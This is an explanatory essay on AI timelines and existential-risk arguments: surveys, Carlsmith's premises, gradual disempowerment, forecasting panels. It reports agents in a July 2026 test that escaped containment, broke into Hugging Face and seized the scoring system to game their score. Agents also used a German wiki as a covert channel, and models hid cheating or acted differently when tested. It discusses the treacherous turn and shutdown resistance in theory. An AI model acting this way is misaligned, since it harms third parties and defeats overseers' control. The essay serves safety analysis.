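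### Who answers

With a 10% response rate, the other 90% may hold different views. One reader of Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found most were similar. This comparison could reveal a shortage of junior researchers, for instance, but not easily a shortage of people who don't take the subject seriously. Grace replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 and conceded that the group's brief account of the 2022 survey may have helped misunderstandings spread.

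The surveys could also be biased towards later dates. Frontier AI companies have been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names, so the 2024 sample probably has too few of their staff. Sarma and colleagues note, however, that the surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. They add that knowledge of AI systems does not give anyone a track record in predicting AGI, and Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting.

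### What researchers expect to follow

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Müller and Bostrom had found a similar spread a decade earlier. Their respondents gave on average a 52% chance to good outcomes and 18% to an existential catastrophe, although the most-cited authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8%.

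AI Impacts also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It used three wordings in 2023:

| What would cause the extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

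The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster. Different people answered the two versions, but the samples were large, and people often judge an event more likely when someone describes how it might happen. So the wording alone can double the median.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reduced these results to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and the mean, which is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

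In December 2024 the median answer to the first wording rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when few people have changed their minds. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, only just enough to put the median there. The small rise in the mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion moved. Even if everyone who didn't respond thinks the risk is negligible, about 760 published AI researchers put it at 10% or higher.

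Audiences can be far more worried than researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the first question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend a talk on whether AI will destroy humanity are not a random sample, and the organisers also changed the wording and offered ranges to choose from, so the comparison mainly shows the risk of relying on self-selected samples.

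AI Impacts also asked its respondents about a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do nearly all research speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 60% within thirty years.

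Researchers worry more about other risks from AI than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher can consistently put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and worry more about existing problems.

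Researchers do not agree on how to respond to these worries. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

American AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the general public. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults. On jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of adults expected a benefit, according to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*. Pew's experts were people in the United States whose work related to AI and who had written for or presented at a recent AI conference. PC Gamer objects that such people have an interest in the technology's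 success. They probably also know more about it, and the comparison can't show which of these explains their optimism. The results are compatible with the figures on extinction, since someone can expect AI to do good over the next twenty years and still see a 10% chance of eventual disaster.

### A forecast that may have failed by 28 years

The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are still too far off to check, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023 the respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

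They thought difficult mathematics would take longer. One task was to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. VentureBeat reported the 2023 answer as 27 years, or 2050. The 2024 respondents put it at about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This date moved later while the date for HLMI moved earlier. The 2054 date was also twelve years after machines were expected to be better than people at everything. Both answers could be right, because human mathematicians might also have needed until 2054, but this is another sign that the answers to different questions don't fit together well.

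In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. It asks whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always stay smooth or can break down. Todd wrote on 24 October that AI "seems to have solved" the problem, but that nobody had yet formally validated the result and doing so could take several years. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey whose organisers were about to send it out when the news came, also reports only that a solution "was announced".

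On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) says that many include proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Two of the manuscripts address only parts of other Millennium problems, so neither would win a prize even if correct. One proves the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects, and the other narrows down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie.

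If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Even if the proof fails, the forecast may have been badly wrong, because the question covered long-standing problems in general and a few of the machine-checked results might qualify.

A median is only a 50% forecast, so an early arrival doesn't by itself show that the respondents were badly calibrated. To judge that, one would need to know the chance they gave to success by 2026. Todd also thinks mathematics is where almost everyone was most mistaken, so it makes the researchers look worse than a randomly chosen task would. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter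 gave it 30% or less.

The miss is a reason to suspect that the surveys' dates for purely intellectual work are too late. It is much weaker evidence about the dates for HLMI, which also requires machines to do physical jobs such as wiring a house.

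## The argument for loss of control since 2014

Researchers' median answers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or 10%. Their reasons for thinking it could happen mostly go back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, one of the two philosophers behind the 2012–2013 survey. Bostrom started from Good's intelligence explosion and asked what a machine far cleverer than people would try to do. He concluded that it could have almost any goal, that most goals would lead it to gather power, and that people might get only one chance to give it an acceptable goal.

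In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. He relied less than earlier writers on an extremely fast intelligence explosion or on a single machine coming to rule the world. He set the deadline at 2070 to remind readers that they or their children should live to see whether he was right.

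Writers often begin with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on people, mainly because people are cleverer. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people design AI systems, so anyone making the argument has to explain how the designers could fail.

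### Building systems that plan

The argument concerns AI systems that beat the best people at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. A chess program makes plans but doesn't qualify, because it models only the game and can't predict the effect of being switched off.

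Bostrom thought such systems were possible partly because brains have physical limits that computers don't share. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run about ten million times faster. This difference suggests that human ability is not the upper limit, although speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, as the long wait after Moravec's supercomputer showed.

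People could instead build many narrow tools, none of which makes plans, and these might do most of the work that customers want. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. He discusses the idea with Wiblin (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. The usual reply is that customers will pay more for a system that finishes a project than for one that only answers questions about it.

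This objection has weakened since 2021 because companies now sell agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and a safer design would have to compete with them for customers. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described agents' progress on a test built from freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed about 40% of the jobs acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

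### Getting the goals wrong

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. If he is right, a machine clever enough to take over would not necessarily be wise enough not to. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not change its goal to winning.

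But the thesis covers only what is possible in principle. High intelligence and decent goals might tend to go together in practice, a caveat that Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. Developers also choose the training data and can reject a model that misbehaves. Answering this objection requires a claim about how people actually make AI.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, says in Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that developers grow modern AI rather than build it. An automatic process adjusts an enormous number of numerical values until the system performs well. The developers understand the process but not the result, so if a model threatens a reporter, they can't find and fix a faulty line of code. The process also rewards good scores, whatever goal produces them, and a system that tries to help will behave like one that tries to get high marks in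 most tests.

Training can have harmful effects that nobody intended. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* describes how a language model began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice after Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, and his colleagues gave it some narrow training. This is good evidence that developers can't yet predict the side effects of training. It is weaker evidence that bad goals are hard to remove, since a little more training might reverse the change.

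Carlsmith was most uncertain about this point. He thought it might help a lot if developers trained strongly against every power-seeking act they observed. Christiano is less hopeful after seeing newer models. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his lectures, he says that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

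Bostrom expects a system with the wrong goal to be worse than a bad product because of "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final goal. A machine could prove more theorems or sell more bottles if it had more money and computing power, and it could do neither if somebody switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, which leaves contamination that is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

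The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the argument projects human ambition onto machines. He argues that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that a machine designed by people need not share the urge. But the argument requires only that a machine can plan. Such a machine could resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task, just as a taxi driver avoids running out of petrol.

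A better objection is that the amount of power worth seeking depends on the goal. Seizing power takes effort and risks discovery, and a system whose only goal is to finish a task this afternoon has little to gain from ruling the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that a system that had seized control of its own reward might be satisfied and stop.

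This probably does make many systems safe. But companies want agents that can work on longer tasks, and even a short task can reward an agent for seizing control. If a test is hard enough, the easiest way to get full marks may be to take over whatever marks it.

### Releasing them too early

A company that suspects its system is unsafe has reasons to hold it back, including the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. Its staff would also suffer in any catastrophe. Carlsmith gives these reasons considerable weight. His fourth premise requires power-seeking systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he points out that companies would have strong incentives to avoid mistakes on that scale.

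But the company that takes the risk keeps the profit, while most of the harm would fall on everybody else. One careless developer is enough to put pressure on the rest. In Toronto, Christiano blamed the attitude that if one company doesn't do something, another will (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He was especially worried that the United States might decide further development was unsafe only after the technology had reached an adversary. It would then have to choose between continuing with something it thought dangerous and stopping while the adversary carried on.

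Testing before release would help if developers could trust the results. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), one precondition of the argument is that some AI systems will be able to detect whether they are in training or in use. Christiano said that systems can already recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what the examiner seems to want. Testing is still useful, but a clean result is now weaker evidence that a system is safe.

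### Failing to correct the mistake

Even a trillion dollars of damage is far from permanent human disempowerment. People have sometimes held back from dangerous technologies. Carlsmith mentions the decline of nuclear power in some countries after accidents, the limited spread of nuclear weapons and the general refusal to clone humans. A frightening AI accident might similarly lead to recalls, new laws and treaties.

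Bostrom described one way this could fail, the "treacherous turn". A system with bad goals would behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise retrain it or switch it off, and would act on those goals only once nobody could stop it. The idea is hard to test because good and bad behaviour can both count as signs of danger. But it suggests there should be a stage when systems try to deceive people and do it badly. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* predicts such warning signs but says they could easily be ambiguous and would come while companies were hurrying to release powerful systems.

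Christiano adds that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. Gibbs reports him saying that if a government then tried to shut the system down, a person on the street might not know whether the problem was the AI, the government or the technology companies.

Carlsmith's last premise is that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Someone could reply that AI systems might build a good future. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people should keep power forever, and he accepts that sharing it with AI systems might turn out to be right. He objects to AI systems forcing that outcome on people who don't yet understand the choice.

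### Multiplying the premises

Each probability in Carlsmith's calculation assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
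| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all people | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and called it highly unstable. When he put low and high estimates into every row, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new figures for the separate premises. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as certain and accepts his other four figures would also get about 10%.

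One objection is that this method makes the answer too low. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise pulls the total down. A forecaster who gives every step 80% gets 26% if the argument is divided into six steps, but 11% if the same argument is divided into ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People may also judge later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have failed badly, so the chance of further failure should be higher than it seems today. Disaster could also happen even if one of the premises is false.

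Carlsmith accepted that these biases were possible. He rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but this was a weak check because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent. He also replied that a short argument can hide conditions that must all hold. Other biases could push his answer up. He noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it, and that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

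*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, tries to model every kind of catastrophe that AGI could cause. It puts the chance that loss of control causes an existential catastrophe at about 6% if AGI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith's original figures give 8% if the first premise is certain. The two estimates are close, but both rest on subjective guesses by people in the same small community.

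### Near-certain doom

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is far greater. The "it" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is superintelligence. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares says the most likely result of building it is the death of everyone on the planet. His claim is conditional and includes no estimate of when or whether anyone will build it.

The main reason for going from 5% to near certainty is the assumption that people could not correct their mistakes. Engineers normally build something, watch it fail and improve it. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* argues that people would have to align a superintelligence on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. Practice on weaker systems helps only if the lessons still apply to a much stronger one.

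The disagreement is largely over how well lessons from weaker systems apply to the critical attempt. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, developers get many attempts at nearly the same problem, and the critical one may not differ much from the one before it. If AI becomes dangerous suddenly, the critical attempt could be very different. Near certainty is justified only if almost nothing people learn from weaker systems helps, and the two have not shown that.

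Published estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a figure of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean human extinction and others include loss of control over society.

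### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A café serves coffee because its customers can pay, and they can pay mostly because somebody needs their work.

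If AI did the work better, that dependence would weaken. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose to firms that didn't. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer taxed. The companies could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for people to reverse the change. All this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

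Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this decline. In "absolute disempowerment", AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet their basic needs. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards nothing. The relative version could look much like abundance, so a rising standard of living would be poor evidence that people were still in control.

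One reply is that people without economic power often keep political power. Governments seek the support of pensioners, for example, though pensioners do little paid work. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's labour. States that live on oil are a closer comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but many other oil states have never become democracies.

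*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI progress would continue without interruption while people lost their influence. Mass unemployment could easily disrupt the economy that pays for the data centres. This would slow the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, though the disruption itself might be very unpleasant.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano used to be one of the more optimistic people in this debate. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He had also foreseen something like the slow decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* summarises the essay as a scenario in which people gradually lose the ability to measure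 whether AI systems are giving them what they want, and systems that seek influence then come to dominate.

In his first lecture, on 9 November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" as people do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought many people would probably die. He said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance would be much lower, because he didn't expect them to go that fast.

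The coin flip is easy to misquote. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, takes it to cover the next three years, but in the transcript published by 80,000 Hours Christiano gives no deadline in that sentence. He also said that he had no quantitative model and that any number was a subjective opinion. His other estimates cover different periods and conditions:

| When | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
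| September 2026 | 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year, 15% within three | None reported |
| November 2026, lectures | About even odds of takeover | Fastest and easiest development |
| November 2026, podcast | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Current course, no slowdown |
| November 2026, podcast | Risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1% | Higher if developers take no precautions that slow them |

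The September figures come from Infobae, and those from the podcast come from Mowshowitz. Assuming that nothing weaker than superintelligence could take over, dividing 10% by one in three implies roughly a 30% chance of losing control if superintelligence arrives within the year. On that reading, a takeover could happen in 2027, but Christiano still thinks the year will more likely pass without one.

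Infobae also reports a sceptical remark by the technology site Gizmodo that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Christiano's change of mind is some evidence against it, since he spent years giving less urgent forecasts. In *Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier interview with Patel, his timeline was a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now says his clearest mistake was expecting slower progress. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have outlined in 2016.

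### Why a short timeline raises the estimate

If an early date made Carlsmith's first premise certain, his answer would rise only to 8%. Having less time to solve the problems in the later premises would have a larger effect. As an illustration, if a rushed schedule also raised the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60%, the result would be 18%.

Rapid progress would leave governments, like alignment researchers, short of time, because they usually take years to pass and enforce laws. Both would have less experience with small failures before they had to deal with large ones. Rapid progress would also make a lead over other developers more valuable. If a year brought as much progress as the previous ten, a possibility Christiano takes seriously, a developer six months ahead would have the equivalent of a five-year lead at the earlier pace.

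Christiano doubts that anyone could slow down in time. According to Gibbs, he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, and told his audience that "our brakes are not good enough". Poor security makes slowing down even harder, because a company that stopped when its newest system looked dangerous would be racing against anyone who stole a copy. Mowshowitz records that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in November that he was very worried people might lose control of their future within three to twelve months.

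The date AGI arrives is only a proxy for the speed of change. AGI in 2030 after steady progress might leave more time to react than AGI in 2045 after a sudden leap. One advantage of an early date is that the dangerous systems would resemble present ones, which would make today's experiments and accidents more informative. A later date helps only if people use the extra years to make AI safer.

### The 2026 incidents

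In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Christiano's account in Infobae, they cheated to get a good score and ended up controlling the OpenAI system that ran the test. OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research later published detailed reports (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In another incident, which OpenAI confirmed, agents used a German wiki as a message board (linked in Shapira, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*).

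The July incident is strong evidence of the agents' ability. They broke into a real company and cooperated in large numbers through an unauthorised channel. Earlier writers had to ask readers to imagine this. But a takeover would require more than breaking into computers. The agents did not have to keep power stations running, win over a population or hold out against people determined to switch them off.

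The evidence about motive is more mixed. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks events went almost as they would in a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large exceptions, and they make the incident a case of cheating on a test, though on an extraordinary scale.

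Still, the agents' behavior fits Bostrom's account of why machines would seek power. They had a narrow aim and showed no particular preference for control, yet they took control of other people's systems because it was useful for that aim, as instrumental convergence predicts. This doesn't show that they would have sought more control once they had their score.

People did regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The July incident was far below a catastrophe on both scales. But OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July, the kind of delay Wiener had feared in 1960.

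There is a good case that these were ordinary engineering faults. The agents pursued a high score because developers had trained them to, the barriers around the test were too weak, and people noticed too late. Engineers know how to work on these problems, with stronger isolation, closer monitoring, less access for agents and scoring that agents can't tamper with. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. People who see AI as a normal technology would expect it to become safer in the same way, and the published reports are a start. The failures were also visible and came before any catastrophe, which is the kind of warning Carlsmith hoped for.

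The comparison with aviation is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, may change its behaviour when an inspector is watching. Better isolation would limit what agents can do but wouldn't change their goals. If penalties sometimes teach agents to hide their cheating, a fall in known incidents could mean either that they have become safer or that they are harder to catch.

Mowshowitz thinks the central disagreement is whether a similar incident with much more capable agents would escalate. After seizing control of their scores, the agents might try to take over the company to stop anyone from reversing the seizure, and then go further to protect themselves. They might also stop there, or people might notice in time to fix the damage. The July incident can't settle this, because people were able to take back control. Better evidence would be whether such incidents become rarer as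 agents improve, measured with checks that the agents can't recognise as tests. Shapira's programme that autumn still had a segment called "The Break-Ins Keep Coming", but a few months is too short to judge the repairs.

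## Compute models, forecasting panels and prediction platforms since 2020

Carlsmith's first premise, that capable planning systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, depends on a forecast of dates. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, had forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Moravec, she compared computers with brains, but she estimated how much computation it takes to train a mind, whereas he had estimated how much computing power it takes to run one.

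### Biological anchors

Cotra's model has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. She started from about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure Carlsmith had worked out and ten times Moravec's revised one.
2. Use biology to guess how much computation the methods of 2020 would need to train a transformative system. Cotra made six such guesses, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. The other four started from a neural network with a size suggested by the brain or the genome, and estimated how much training it would need.
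3. Give each anchor a weight and combine them into one set of probabilities for the computation required.
4. Project three trends: better algorithms reduce the requirement, cheaper chips provide more computation per dollar, and companies spend more on their largest training run.
5. For each year, read off the chance that the largest affordable training run is big enough, meaning that dollars spent × computation per dollar is at least the requirement.

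The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, but compound growth reduces the effect of this difference on the forecast dates. Suppose, with invented figures, that training needs 100,000 times more computation than anyone can afford today, or about 17 doublings. If algorithmic efficiency, chip performance and spending each double every two and a half years, together they provide three doublings in that time and close the gap in about 14 years. A requirement ten times larger would add only about three years. The dates therefore depend heavily on how long the trends continue. Spending can't keep doubling for decades, and Cotra capped it at about 1% of the largest economy's output.

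The model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be attainable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to a comparison of forecasts by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra thought the near-term figures were probably too high, because a lack of data or testing could delay a system that companies could already afford to train. She thought the long-term figures were probably too low, because someone might by then have found an entirely different method. Her own median was 2050, but two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because progress had been fast and partly because she now thought AI able to automate much of AI research would be enough.

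Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Moravec's forecast had already failed in this way. Yudkowsky also thought that a new method could suddenly make the requirement much smaller, so he did not see his criticism as a reason to expect AI later. His objection is strongest against the anchors themselves and weaker against the more modest idea that AI improves as people use more computation, which has held up well since 2020.

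The model is also sensitive to its economic inputs. Hadshar reports that when some of them come from superforecasters and Cotra's estimates of the training requirement stay the same, the chance by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%. The median moves from shortly after 2050 to somewhere between 2070 and 2100. But 80,000 Hours points out that these superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training computation have already proved wrong, so their inputs are a weak reason to prefer the later date.

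### The 2022 tournament

These superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, put them into teams and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

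One question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. This avoids a long definition, but forecasters have to guess at Bostrom's standards. A second question asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews and learn an old Atari game. The median answers were:

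| Group | Number answering the Bostrom question | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year, advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

The groups nearly agreed about 2100, but for 2050 the experts' figure was more than twice the superforecasters'. The AI experts' 9% for 2030 comes from only five people. Hadshar quotes one team's summary, which attributes the split to what members extrapolated from. Members who forecast early dates looked at the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who forecast late dates looked at about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions.

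A survey after the tournament suggests that many of these opinions were not settled. The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, lower than their figure for 2050 on the Bostrom question. That difference is understandable, because more people answered and the new definition required AI that could fully replace human labour, or something equally profound. Their answers on economic growth are harder to excuse. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% by 2100, even though a later deadline can't make an event less likely. The experts' figures, 16% and 10%, have the same fault. Unless the Institute used different kinds of average for the two dates, many people were making up numbers, much like the researchers who answered AI Impacts.

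The groups disagreed more about whether AI would cause human extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, which adds that structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. This is disappointing, because the Institute had designed the tournament to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Both groups had months and a financial incentive to do so. The experts could have shared any decisive fact they knew about AI, and the superforecasters could have explained why they thought the experts were too worried.

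Other superforecasters expected AGI much sooner. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent forecasting record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It defined AGI by a Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts, which explains some of the difference. Selection probably explains more, since 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members had a particular interest in AI and the tournament's superforecasters knew less about it.

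### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus forecasts update continuously, so they show changes of opinion sooner than a survey does. The platform's users forecast two AGI milestones, each of which requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test at the standard of a former annual contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, using text, images and audio |
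| Knowledge and language | Resolve at least 90% of ambiguous pronouns in a standard test | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Beat 75% of candidates on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Fourth condition | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
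| Median in October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

80,000 Hours treats the tournament's "advanced AI" as equivalent to Metaculus's harder milestone, but the tournament replaced the task of assembling a model car with that of playing an Atari game. This gave the superforecasters an easier target, at least for anyone who thinks robotics lags behind other areas of AI. Yet in October 2022 their median forecast was 2060, while Metaculus's was 2040.

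In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was about fifty years away. It had fallen to 2040 by October 2022 and to 2031 by early 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, it had moved later by February 2026, to 2033, with a 25% chance of general AI by 2029. Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 on 26 July 2026.

Some of that delay comes only from the passing of time. A forecaster who gave a 25% chance by 2027 at the start of 2025 had put about 8% on 2025. When the year ended without AGI, removing those 8 points would have delayed the median by about one year. The other year of delay probably came from forecasters changing their minds, or from a change in who was forecasting.

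The forecast date for weakly general AI is almost the same as it was in October 2022, although AI has improved enormously. The conditions may be part of the reason, because somebody has to run all four tests on one system, and the contest that set the standard for the Turing test has ended. Companies also have little reason to show that their newest models can learn a video game from 1984. The forecast may now depend partly on when someone will run the tests, which would make it a poor guide to what AI can do.

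### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

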